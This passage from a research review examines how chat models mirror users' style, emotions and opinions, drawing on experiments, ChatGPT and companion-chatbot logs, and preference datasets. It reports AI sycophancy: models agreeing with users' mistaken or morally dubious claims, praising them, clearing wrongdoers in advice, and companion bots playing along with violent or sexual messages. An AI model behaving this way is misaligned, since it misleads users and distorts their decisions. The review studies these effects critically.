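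A bigger problem is that the two versions may hardly have differed in how much they mirrored users. LSM between user and chatbot fell during conversations with the fixed chatbot and held steadier with the adaptive one, but the averages were not significantly different. This isn't surprising, because Blevins and colleagues found that language models tend to pick up the style of a conversation without any instruction. The experiment therefore compares one method of adaptation with a chatbot's ordinary behaviour, not with an absence of mirroring.

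Brandt and Wang suggest that people liked the adaptive version less because its changing instructions made its personality seem unstable. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their questionnaire asked whether the chatbot had kept a consistent style, but the paper does not report the answers. Alternatively, the added instructions may have made the replies worse. The satisfaction score included questions about response quality and helpfulness, so worse replies would have lowered it even if nobody minded the style.

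A control from the head-copying experiments could separate these explanations. Some participants could talk to a chatbot that adapted, turn by turn, to somebody else's messages. If they disliked it as much as one that adapted to their own, the constant adjustment would be the cause, whereas if they disliked it more, matching the participant would have some value.

### Matched wording and conversational style

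Spillner and Wenig (2021), in *Talk to Me on My Level*, built a chatbot that matched its wording to the user's, as people do in conversation, and tested it online with 75 people. The matched wording reduced users' frustration and made the task feel like less work.

Those benefits concern how much effort users make, not how much they like the chatbot. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues found that copying people's words for objects did not improve their ratings of a partner, so both results could be right. If a customer asks about a "top-up" and the chatbot answers about a "balance replenishment", the customer has to work out whether these are the same thing. Using the customer's word saves that effort, and raters might well reward the clearer reply whether or not it makes the chatbot more likeable.

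The evidence for matching a user's broader conversational style is weaker than it is sometimes said to be. In *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019), the 30 participants did not trust the matching agent significantly more than the control (*p* = .22), and they rated the interaction about the same with both (*p* = .837). Brandt and Wang nevertheless cite the paper among studies showing that alignment can increase trust, particularly for users with a considerate, less involved way of talking.

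The more considerate speakers rated the matching agent more trustworthy on average (4.56 against 3.6), while the other speakers showed no difference. But the difference in matching's effect between the two groups was not significant either (*p* = .079). If the experiment had 15 people in each condition, it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a moderate effect (*d* = 0.5). The experiment provides only weak evidence for or against a benefit from matching.

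### Assistants that use a group's dialect

A chatbot that adopts a community's way of speaking, or sociolect, may seem to be claiming membership in that community. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) studied two sociolects in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang.

Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant suggested an answer to each question, and participants could accept it or work out their own. The assistant wrote in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own sociolect for the other. The share of suggestions that participants accepted is a better measure of compliance than a question about trust, because it records what people did.

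Speakers of African American English accepted slightly more suggestions from the standard assistant (*d* = 0.12). They also trusted it more (*d* = 0.19), found it more satisfying (*d* = 0.20) and less frustrating (*d* = 0.21), and preferred it when they had to choose between the two (*d* = 0.44). As in Wicher and colleagues' experiment with paintings, the effect was larger in the forced choice than on the rating scales.

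Queer slang speakers were more divided, with no significant overall preference and no significant differences in trust, satisfaction or acceptance of suggestions. The assistant that used Queer slang frustrated them more (*d* = 0.245), but they also felt more connected to it (*d* = 0.23). A rater with both reactions could reasonably pick either assistant, depending on whether they were asked about company or help.

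Participants' comments suggest several reasons for the dislike, though one wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Another pointed out that even people who use this slang don't use it constantly. GPT-4 had produced the slang by imitating celebrities such as RuPaul, so some exaggeration was likely. This looks like the over-accommodation that Giles describes, and a subtler imitation might avoid it. It would not satisfy the participant who objected to AI using African American English at all, especially if the programmer was not Black.

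The assistants matched a group's way of speaking rather than a participant's last message, so they did not mirror anyone in the strict sense. GPT-4 had generated their phrases in advance, and participants never wrote to them. The statistics cover only the 400 or so people in each group who recognised the sociolect. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about conspicuous copying, which the older laboratory studies mostly left out, but not about subtle copying, such as an assistant dropping a capital letter because the user did.

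### Copied expressions and attentive words

In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Shamlian and colleagues (2026) separately varied affective mirroring and warm, attentive language. Twenty adults wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to a virtual counsellor running on GPT-4o mini. Each had four short conversations about moderately personal questions.

In two conversations, the counsellor was prompted to acknowledge feelings, offer light reassurance and refer to details of what the participant had said. In the other two, it was prompted to use professional, task-focused language. In one conversation of each kind, the counsellor also copied the participant's expressions and posture, usually after two to four seconds. It smiled, lowered its brow, tilted its head or slouched when the participant did.

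Participants rated the counsellor on 12 traits, such as warm and supportive, and these ratings made up an empathy score. Attentive words raised the average score from 44.4 to 51.3 (*p* = .013). Copied expressions and posture raised it from 46.5 to 49.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .273). Copying did not significantly improve participants' general impression of the counsellor either. It made the counsellor seem more human, but this effect fell just short of significance (*p* = .052).

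Copying may still have an effect. The published statistics imply a 95% interval for its effect on empathy of roughly −2 to 8 points, which includes a benefit as large as the 7 points that attentive words added. With 20 people, the experiment can establish that words helped, but not that they helped more than copying.

Gomez and colleagues also checked whether people gave better ratings when the counsellor had copied them for longer. They found no significant link across all participants. Among the eight women, longer copying went with higher ratings for empathy (correlation .53, *p* = .035), but the test treated each woman's two conversations as if they came from different people. The copying also may not have caused the higher ratings, because the counsellor could copy a smile only if the participant smiled, and people presumably smile more at a counsellor they already like.

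The counsellor's attentive replies included some mirroring of participants' wording. One participant liked that it "used specific words I used", and another noticed it repeating and rephrasing answers. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the borrowed vocabulary, or from how it showed that the counsellor was listening. However, the prompt did not ask the counsellor to sound sad or worried along with the participant.

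In *Embodied Empathy*, Ye, Phang and colleagues (2026) tested emotional mirroring based on text. Sixteen adults used a therapy app for eight days, and each created an avatar of themselves as a child. Software classified the emotion in the user's messages and the avatar acted it out. Some users found this engaging and wanted to keep talking. Others saw the avatar react to neutral messages or adopt a pose of intense fear that one called "weird and unexpected".

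The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that mirroring improved anything. It does illustrate a risk that is greater when copying emotion than when copying style. An assistant can see exactly how a user punctuates, but it has to guess what the user feels and how strongly. A terrified reply may make a mildly worried person more worried. Neither experiment compared a written reply that claims to share the user's anger or distress with an equally warm but calm one.

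### Taking the user's side, with and without praise

A sycophantic reply often combines agreement with praise. Sun and Wang (2026) separated the two in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, in which 224 Americans each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Every chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then took the participant's side, giving supporters only benefits and sceptics only risks, while the other two kept presenting both. Within each pair, one chatbot offered praise such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other kept a professional tone.

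Taking the participant's side reduced reactance, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel pushed. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the chatbots that took the participant's side and 2.75 with the balanced ones (*p* = .004). On this measure, people's responses to stance mirroring were largely consistent with the argument about preference training.

The effect of taking sides on authenticity ratings depended on whether the chatbot also gave praise. Participants rated authenticity by answering questions such as whether the chatbot seemed insincere or was pretending in order to please. With praise, the chatbot that took sides scored 3.55 out of 7 and the balanced one scored 4.03. Without praise, the one that took sides scored higher, at 4.09 compared with 3.71. This reversal was significant (*p* = .033), but the published standard errors suggest that neither gap would be significant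 on its own (*p*-values of about .09 and .19).

Participants' comments help to explain the pattern. Twenty-six people were sceptical of the chatbot that both agreed and praised, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a man whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone believed it did so because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars", although it had been prompted to agree with him whatever he thought. If this reaction is common, people would give lower ratings to flattery they recognise but still reward agreement they mistake for an independent judgement.

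Sun and Wang conclude that agreement raises trust when the tone is neutral and lowers it when the tone is complimentary. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, in this case authenticity. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so anyone who disliked the chatbot for some other reason could have marked it down on both. The paper does not directly compare trust across the four chatbots.

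The difference in tone may also have been weak. Participants scored the praising chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and friendly, and the neutral ones 4.81. The idea that praise exposes agreement as a tactic is good, but it needs a replication with a stronger contrast in tone.

### Choosing an agreeable chatbot

People may say they dislike a flatterer and still go back to one, so Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave participants a reason to be honest about which chatbot they wanted. Their experiment was by far the largest, with 1,510 American adults who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. One was how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and others involved investing money or working out a tax bill.

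Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help or discussed the decision for about three minutes with a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. On average, 62% of the considerations raised by the ordinary version of the chatbot supported the participant's initial leaning. A second version had an extra line in its prompt telling it to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning". This line raised the share to 77% and made the replies more agreeable and flattering.

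Participants did not reward the extra agreement. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the more agreeable version 0.07 points less useful (*p* < .01) and 0.03 points less enjoyable (*p* < .05) than the ordinary one. After each conversation, they also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one next time, knowing that the researchers would act on one such choice for 1% of participants. They asked to keep the more agreeable version 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one (*p* < .10).

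That difference is small and could be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points, which is narrow enough to make a substantial preference for extra agreement very unlikely in these tasks. Participants asked to keep GPT-5.2 between five and six points more often than GPT-4o, so this choice could reveal a preference when there was one.

Conlon and Schwardmann avoid claiming that people dislike agreement. The ordinary chatbot may already have agreed about as much as people wanted, in which case more agreement would put them off. This would fit Giles's account of a preferred level of convergence. It would also be consistent with the strong liking for agreement in the experiment with paintings, because the less agreeable confederate there usually disagreed, while even the less agreeable chatbot here mostly supported the participant.

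The extra line increased flattery as well as support, so participants may have disliked the flattery. Few people's self-respect depends on a hypothetical tax bill, so the result might also be different for a more personal question, such as whether they had been right to shout at their sister.

### Agreement and what people decide

Making the chatbot more agreeable changed its effect on decisions, even though people did not prefer the more agreeable version. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of participants who had started out leaning in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 (*p* < .001), while the more agreeable one narrowed it by only 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant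 (*p* < .001).

Even the ordinary chatbot's effect would have surprised most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% of whom expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the two groups further apart. The likely explanation for the actual effect is that the chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked, even though it favoured their side. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more agreeable version reduced errors by less, though that difference was not always significant, and it made people more certain of their answers.

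The chatbot's arguments seem to have mattered more than its tone. Its share of supporting arguments best predicted people's choices, followed by agreeable language and then flattery. This is another reason to measure stance separately from tone. Removing compliments from an assistant would make it sound less sycophantic but could leave most of its influence on decisions intact.

Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars. Most people with a clear opinion kept it or held it more strongly afterwards. This was more common when the chatbot had taken their side (68% with praise, 73% without) than when it had stayed balanced (60% with praise, 57% without). They did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

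Effects may be stronger where people have more at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a past conflict than an anti-sycophantic one did. They also cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes about four divisive political issues, but models explicitly told to be sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes did.

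### Comparing style, emotion and stance

The table sets out the main experiments. "Liking" includes related ratings such as satisfaction, and "compliance" includes changed decisions and opinions.

| Kind | Experiment | People | What the researchers varied | Liking | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Brandt and Wang | 162 | Prompt adapted to the user every turn, or fixed | Lower satisfaction with adaptation; no significant effect on rapport or trust | Not measured |
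| Style | Basoah and colleagues | 985 | User's sociolect, or standard English | Worse for African American English; mixed for Queer slang | Slightly lower for African American English; no significant effect for Queer slang |
| Emotion | Gomez and colleagues | 20 | Copied expressions and posture, or none | No significant effect | Not measured |
| Stance | Sun and Wang | 224 | Taking the user's side, or staying balanced | Less irritation; authenticity depended on tone | No significant overall change in attitudes |
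| Stance | Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | Extra support for the user's leaning, or the ordinary amount | Slightly lower | Choices stayed closer to the first leaning |

The single experiment on emotion is so small that its null result means little, while the last row of the table draws on about 10,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, the control lacked the behaviour being tested. Brandt and Wang, and Conlon and Schwardmann, instead used a fairly ordinary chatbot as the control, which may already match users' style and favour their opinions. Those two experiments can therefore show whether people want more mirroring than they now get, but not whether they would miss it if it disappeared.

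Preference training starts from a model's existing behaviour, so its effect on mirroring depends on whether raters want more mirroring than the model already provides. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly did not want more agreement. If raters everywhere shared their slight distaste for extra agreement, and a reward model learned it accurately, optimisation would make assistants agree with users less over time.

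OpenAI's experience with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests the opposite, but user feedback was only one suspected cause of the update's sycophancy, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. The situations also differed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants discussed decisions that a researcher had set, while ChatGPT's users bring their own quarrels, plans and fears, and some of them want to hear that they are right. An experiment that let such users choose between an agreeable assistant and a balanced one for help with their own problems would be much better evidence of which behavior their feedback rewards.

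## How much deployed chat models mirror their users

Researchers have studied how much ordinary chat models copy people's style by having models take over one side of human conversations and by analysing logs of real chats. Most of the evidence on copied emotion comes from companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner.

### Models in place of a human speaker

The experiment by Blevins and colleagues, mentioned earlier as evidence that base models copy style, also compared models with people. The researchers used eight Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. Each model read at least the first five turns of a dialogue, then wrote one speaker's lines for the rest. The dialogues were film scripts, interviews from the American radio network NPR, and everyday conversations written for learners of English.

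The researchers could compare each model reply with what the human speaker had said at the same point, and with a random line from another conversation. They tested 16 models on three collections of dialogue, for a total of 48 cases. In 38 of these (79.2%), the models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than people did. They repeated significantly more proper nouns, such as the names of people and places, in 35.4% of cases. For function words, the share of cases ranged from about 10% to 56%, depending on the category of function word.

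Blevins and colleagues also report that models matched the length of the previous turn more closely than people did in 62.5% of cases, but this figure is unreliable. The models' length scores for the radio interviews and the film scripts are identical to five decimal places, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

In the everyday conversations, about 24% of the words in a person's reply had appeared in the previous turn, only slightly more than the 21% for a random line. The share was 31–34% for the base models and 24–30% for the post-trained models.

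Some of the apparent copying of function words occurs because both speakers leave them out. In one dialogue, a customer says, "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while a base Llama model asks about delivery. The customer used no quantifier (a word such as "some" or "many"), and neither did the model, so it gets a better language style matching score than the florist. But the largest base Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did whether or not the previous speaker had used one, so leaving them out was a general tendency and not a response to the partner.

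### How post-training changes copied style

Post-trained models reused a smaller share of the previous turn's words than their base versions did in all 24 comparisons (eight pairs of models on three collections). Every base model reused a larger share than humans did on every collection, while the post-trained models did so in only 14 of 24 cases.

Proper nouns were the exception. In the everyday and film dialogues, all the post-trained models repeated them significantly more than people did, while the base models stayed much closer to the human rate. In the radio interviews, people repeated many proper nouns, the base models repeated far fewer, and post-training brought the models closer to the human rate.

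Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models copy words because their training rewards a close fit with the preceding text, whereas post-training encourages models to add something new. But reply length could also explain part of the fall in copying. The everyday conversations average only 13 words per turn, so a longer reply has few different words to reuse, and its share of copied words drops even if the model's tendency to copy hasn't weakened.

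*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) examined this problem for grammar, using the same models' replies to the everyday conversations. A program broke each sentence into grammar rules, such as one that forms a noun phrase from an article and a noun. Eberstadt then counted how many rules from the previous turn reappeared in the reply.

Post-trained models copied less grammar than base models when Eberstadt compared replies with equal amounts of grammatical structure. The odds that a post-trained model would reuse a rule from the previous turn were about 40% lower than for a base model. Base models had about twice the human odds or more, while three of the post-trained models were indistinguishable from people. Without this adjustment, copying appeared to increase after post-training in all eight pairs of models. Base models reused between 14% and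 17% of the previous turn's rules, and post-trained models reused between 19% and 26%. But the post-trained replies also overlapped more with random turns from other conversations, because they contained more grammatical structure.

The post-trained model's reply was, however, closer in meaning to the previous turn than the base model's in all eight pairs. Together with the result for proper nouns, this suggests that post-training makes models follow a person's topic more closely and their style less closely. But the measure of meaning has no random baseline, and the researchers cut off every reply at 40 tokens (words or parts of words), so the result may mostly show that post-trained models respond to the topic sooner.

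These results strengthen the case that models copy users' style mainly because they are trained to predict text, rather than because copying wins approval. Post-training may weaken the copying by teaching models to write to everyone in the same polished style, even when a user writes sloppily. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the post-training examples as polished, structured text that raters prefer, covering a much narrower range than the web.

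Another result from Blevins and colleagues fits text prediction. They compared each model's first line with all five earlier turns. On most measures, the line was closer to the earlier turns of the speaker the model had replaced than to the partner's, and people showed the same pattern. A good predictor would produce this pattern by continuing a character's established voice, but a model simply trying to resemble its partner would not.

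But the comparison can't rule out an effect of ratings, because it treats post-training as a single step. Suppose supervised fine-tuning cut a model's reuse of words from 33% to 22%, and preference training then raised it to 26%. The finished model would copy less than the base model even though preference training had increased copying. To detect this, researchers would need to run the same test on versions of a model saved before and after preference training.

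### Copied words in real ChatGPT conversations

The later study by Blevins uses real conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Blevins took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and calculated convergence scores, which measure how much more often a speaker uses a feature when the partner has just used it. Blevins compared the English conversations with two collections of human ones, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

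| Convergence in English | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's users | Everyday dialogues | Ubuntu: person asking / helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.022 / 0.020 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 / 0.011 |
| Common nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.104 / 0.103 |

For function words, ChatGPT converged on its users about twice as much as they converged on it, and for nouns, about three times as much. Except on negations, users converged on ChatGPT much as people do on each other. ChatGPT's average scores were also higher than its users' in the other seven languages. Its function-word score ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian.

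ChatGPT did not steadily copy more as conversations went on. Blevins tested 32 trends, one for each combination of language, speaker and kind of word. Ten were significant, some rising and others falling. In English, ChatGPT's score for nouns rose slightly with each turn, while in Chinese it fell sharply.

The high score for nouns, the most striking result, is probably the least informative about mirroring. Blevins counted the 100 most frequent nouns in each language, which in English include "code", "function", "file" and "error". Suppose ChatGPT uses "code" in 10% of all its replies, but in 70% of its replies to messages that contain the word. The score would be 0.60, even though it is hard to answer a programmer's question about code without using the word. The 10% baseline includes conversations about recipes and holidays, so the formula counts staying on topic as convergence.

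Blevins tried to limit this problem by choosing nouns with at least one synonym in a dictionary database. But a dictionary synonym isn't always a natural alternative in conversation. Few programmers, for example, would call a file a "data set". A stricter test would count only cases where either word would fit, as Lelonkiewicz and colleagues did with "eraser" and "rubber".

The Ubuntu chats offer some evidence against this explanation. The helpers also had to stay on topic, yet they converged on nouns no more than the people asking for help did, and far less than ChatGPT. However, the English ChatGPT sample contains about ten times as many words as the Ubuntu sample for the same number of conversations. This could explain some of the difference, since a long answer about a broken printer will probably mention the printer, the driver and the error, while a helper may just type "try restarting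 it".

Length could also inflate the score for negations. Longer messages are more likely to contain "not", and if they receive longer answers, those answers will contain more negations too. Negations also carry content. If somebody asks why a program does not start, a good answer may well need a "not" to explain the problem.

Repeating a user's noun is also different from agreeing on a name for something. When people repeatedly describe the same pictures to each other, their descriptions become shorter and more stable as they agree on names. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people form such conventions with other people, and models with other models, but people and models don't form them together. So a model may reuse a user's words without adapting to the user as a human partner would.

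The logs contain only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, studied a newer model, GPT-4o, in 1,319 English WildChat conversations with at least five exchanges each. They compared the mix of function words in each reply with the mix in the user's previous message and in a random message from another conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's replies were 0.068 more similar to the user's message than to the random one. The equivalent difference for users' replies to GPT-4o was 0.037. The 0.068 matches Blevins's score only by coincidence, because the measures are different.

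GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, where the gap was 0.171. The gap then stayed at around 0.068. Users, by contrast, moved gradually towards the model's use of pronouns. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model responds strongly to the opening message, possibly with help from stored memories or custom instructions that the logs do not show. The opening message may also describe the whole task, while later ones are short requests like "make it shorter", which give the model much less style to match.

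Topic is a confound here too, because the random messages could be about anything. GPT-4o was most similar to its users in its use of articles and prepositions, which Chen and colleagues consider related to topic rather than to personal relationships. They break down the results by subject only for users, whose similarity to GPT-4o was 0.055 in conversations about coding and 0.018 in those that fit none of their categories.

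Two other results suggest that chat models copy their users' style less often than these scores imply. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference paper on 148,484 conversations between people and AI in mainland China and Hong Kong, found that the two sides converged in meaning about 77% of the time but diverged in language about 57% of the time. When they did adapt, the AI adapted more than the people did.

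The other result comes from a controlled experiment. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style was direct, and the other used hedges such as "maybe", questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and warm adjectives. Markers of politeness were 7 to 60 times as frequent in the second version, but the drafts GPT-4 wrote in response were not significantly more polite.

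The drafts became less formal when the request was softer, but the style of the request explained no more than about 8% of the variation in politeness, formality or confidence between drafts of the same kind. Drafts also vary with their subject, so this low figure doesn't rule out mirroring. Mirroring may also be weaker in this task than in conversation, since a resignation letter should suit the employer who will read it, even if the request for it was chatty.

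### Why these studies cannot show a motive

Researchers can't tell from a conversation log alone why a model repeated a user's words. Suppose a user writes, "my wifi doesnt work upstairs", and the assistant answers, "If your wifi doesn't work upstairs, try moving the router." The model may have repeated the phrase because text tends to repeat itself, because using the user's words makes the answer clearer, or because raters preferred such answers.

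Blevins and colleagues favour the first explanation because base models learn from complete documents, often by a single author, so continuing in the same style is usually correct. Eberstadt raises the third as a possibility but says the data do not identify the cause. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* also suggests that human feedback could push models towards users' expressions. It gives reasons to doubt that models adapt as people do, including that models do not have the same need to save effort.

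GPT-4o adapts strongly in its first reply, but this timing doesn't show whether the adaptation is automatic or a habit that training rewarded, because both would be present from the first reply. Researchers can separate the causes only by changing one of them, for example by training the same model with different rewards.

### Emotion in companion chats

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies of affective mirroring. It used more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A vision model transcribed the screenshots with about 90% accuracy. A second program, trained on Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, then scored each message from 0 to 1 on each of eight emotions.

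The researchers estimated how much a chatbot's emotion score rose with the score of the user's previous message. A slope of 1 would mean that the chatbot's score rose as much as the user's, and a slope of 0 that it did not change with the user's. The paper's text reports slopes from 0.089 to 0.333, but its table lists a lower value for surprise.

| Emotion | Slope | Chatbots' average compared with users' |
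|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | Higher |
| Love | 0.308 | No significant difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.166 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | No significant difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | No significant difference |

When a user's joy score was 0.3 higher, the chatbot's next joy score was about 0.1 higher on average. For anger, the same difference corresponded to an increase of only about 0.03. All the slopes were statistically significant, but the chatbots only partly matched users' emotions, and they matched joy and love much more than anger or fear.

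Chu and colleagues also looked at emotional spikes, meaning the first message in a conversation where a user's score for an emotion passed 0.5. For all eight emotions, the chatbots' next replies scored above their usual average for that emotion. The researchers describe this as amplifying the user's feelings, which overstates the result. If a chatbot's anger score averaged 0.02 and rose to 0.06 after a user's score of 0.7, that would count as a rise, but the reply would still be much calmer than the message.

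Another of their tests shows very little. The average similarity between users' and chatbots' emotions was 0.46, significantly above zero. But none of the emotion scores can be negative, so this kind of similarity can't be negative either, and almost any set of conversations would give an average significantly above zero. They also found that users' and chatbots' emotions followed each other more closely in real conversations than in randomly paired ones, which is better evidence of mirroring.

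The scores also cannot distinguish sharing an emotion from talking about it. "You sound heartbroken, and I'm sorry" and "I'm heartbroken too" could both score high for sadness, but only the second is affective mirroring.

For sexual, violent, harassing and self-harm content, the researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to find the user's first extreme message, then had GPT-4.1 classify the chatbot's response. Chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassing ones, and refused or deflected fewer than 10%. By contrast, about 12% of the replies to mentions of self-harm were polite refusals, and about 27% were incoherent or did not answer. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4.1's labels matched people's in only 61% of a sample of 100. Many of the conversations were also role-play, in which a violent reply may just continue the story.

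The sample probably overstates how common such exchanges are. People choose which screenshots to post, and humour was the most common theme in comments on the harmful ones, so a chatbot screaming back at its user is more likely to be posted than one calmly changing the subject. The screenshots are also short, with a median of five turns, so they show little about what happens over weeks of conversation.

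A more recent study suggests that Replika often answers an emotion with a different one. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had simulated users talk to Replika and classified both sides' emotions. Apart from neutral messages, the simulated users most often expressed approval, desire and confusion, while Replika most often expressed curiosity and caring. These totals can't show how Replika answered any particular message, but the two sides' totals would be more alike if Replika mostly copied users' emotions.

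General assistants seem to mix acknowledging users' emotions with claiming to share them. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, analysed 75 conversations in which people had sought emotional support from assistants such as ChatGPT. Of the 24 participants, 14 had received replies that reflected their feelings back, often beginning with words such as "That must've felt". But some replies expressed the emotion as the assistant's own, such as "This. Is. Infuriating" and "I feel this in my bones".

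Ten participants' assistants also adopted words or names the participants liked. One participant wrote "lol" in brackets and received "LOL" in brackets back. But the assistants wrote much longer messages than the participants, averaging 266 words to their 38, and some participants complained about the length. The sample is small, and participants chose which conversations to share, so the counts do not show how common any of this is among users in general.

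Chu and colleagues call emotional entanglement an inevitable by-product of training on human preferences, but they did not compare chatbots before and after such training. A companion chatbot's role could produce much of the same behaviour. In the study of Replika, the researchers set each account to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. A base model asked to write a loving partner's lines would probably also respond to joy with joy, because partners in fiction usually do.

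## What preference data and reward models favour

Conversation logs show how much a chat model mirrors its users, but not whether people's ratings made it do so. The comparisons that developers use in preference training offer more direct evidence. Researchers can check whether people chose the replies that mirrored the user, and whether reward models learned to score such replies higher. They have mostly checked for agreement with the user's views, so the evidence is much better for stance than for style or emotion.

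### Agreement in people's choices

An early test appears in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, including truthfulness and how well each reply matched the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when the other features stayed the same.

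Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of a win. Truthful replies also won more often. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so matching the user could raise it from 50% to about 56% at most. Even an effect this small could matter, because a 55% win rate was enough to raise mirroring from 40% to 64% in the earlier worked example.

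This doesn't show that people reward agreement with mistakes, because a reply that agrees with the user can also be correct, as when the user says that the Earth orbits the Sun. The analysis treated truthfulness and agreement as separate features, but it relied on GPT-4 to judge both.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues dealt with this problem by grading the users' claims as well as the replies. A language model gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, then placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its grades matched those of most human graders on 92% of a test sample. The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

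| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

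In all three datasets, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but ties were the most common outcome, and the gap in Community Alignment was tiny. People often favoured agreement because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple view that raters generally like being flattered.

Even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right, a reward model might learn to favour agreement in general if most of the claims in its training data are true. Optimising an assistant against that reward model could then make it agree more often with false claims.

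The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying, because voters there, who judge replies to their own messages, favoured replies that supported mistaken views about right and wrong or about other people. Their preference for agreement was about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones (16.3 points against 7.8). These results would fit the idea that people want more agreement about their own quarrels than Conlon and Schwardmann's participants wanted about assigned tasks.

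In HH-RLHF, however, the preference for agreement was smaller when the stakes were high. The 23-point gap could rest on a fairly small sample, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, the two replies usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may have been better in other ways.

### Advice, and whose side to take

Users who ask for advice often state no opinion for a model to copy. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for replies that protect the user's self-image. Their test, ELEPHANT, compares models' answers with people's. Part of it uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had left rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The top commenter blamed the poster, while GPT-4o called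 the poster's intentions "commendable".

On average, the eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the top commenter had blamed the poster. They made the opposite mistake, blaming a poster the commenter had cleared, in about 25% of cases. The models therefore leaned towards leniency, but they weren't necessarily taking the user's side. They might have been just as lenient if the park keeper had written the post and asked about the litterer. Testing them on the same story told from both sides would separate these explanations.

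Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same behaviours in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect, hedged language than rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, such as the assumption that a colleague is "difficult". Accepting the user's framing is the measure closest to stance mirroring, so this part of the study gives little support to the idea that raters reward mirroring. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a 2026 version of the paper covered four datasets and found significant but small differences in favour of sycophantic replies overall.

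### How reward models and AI judges score agreement

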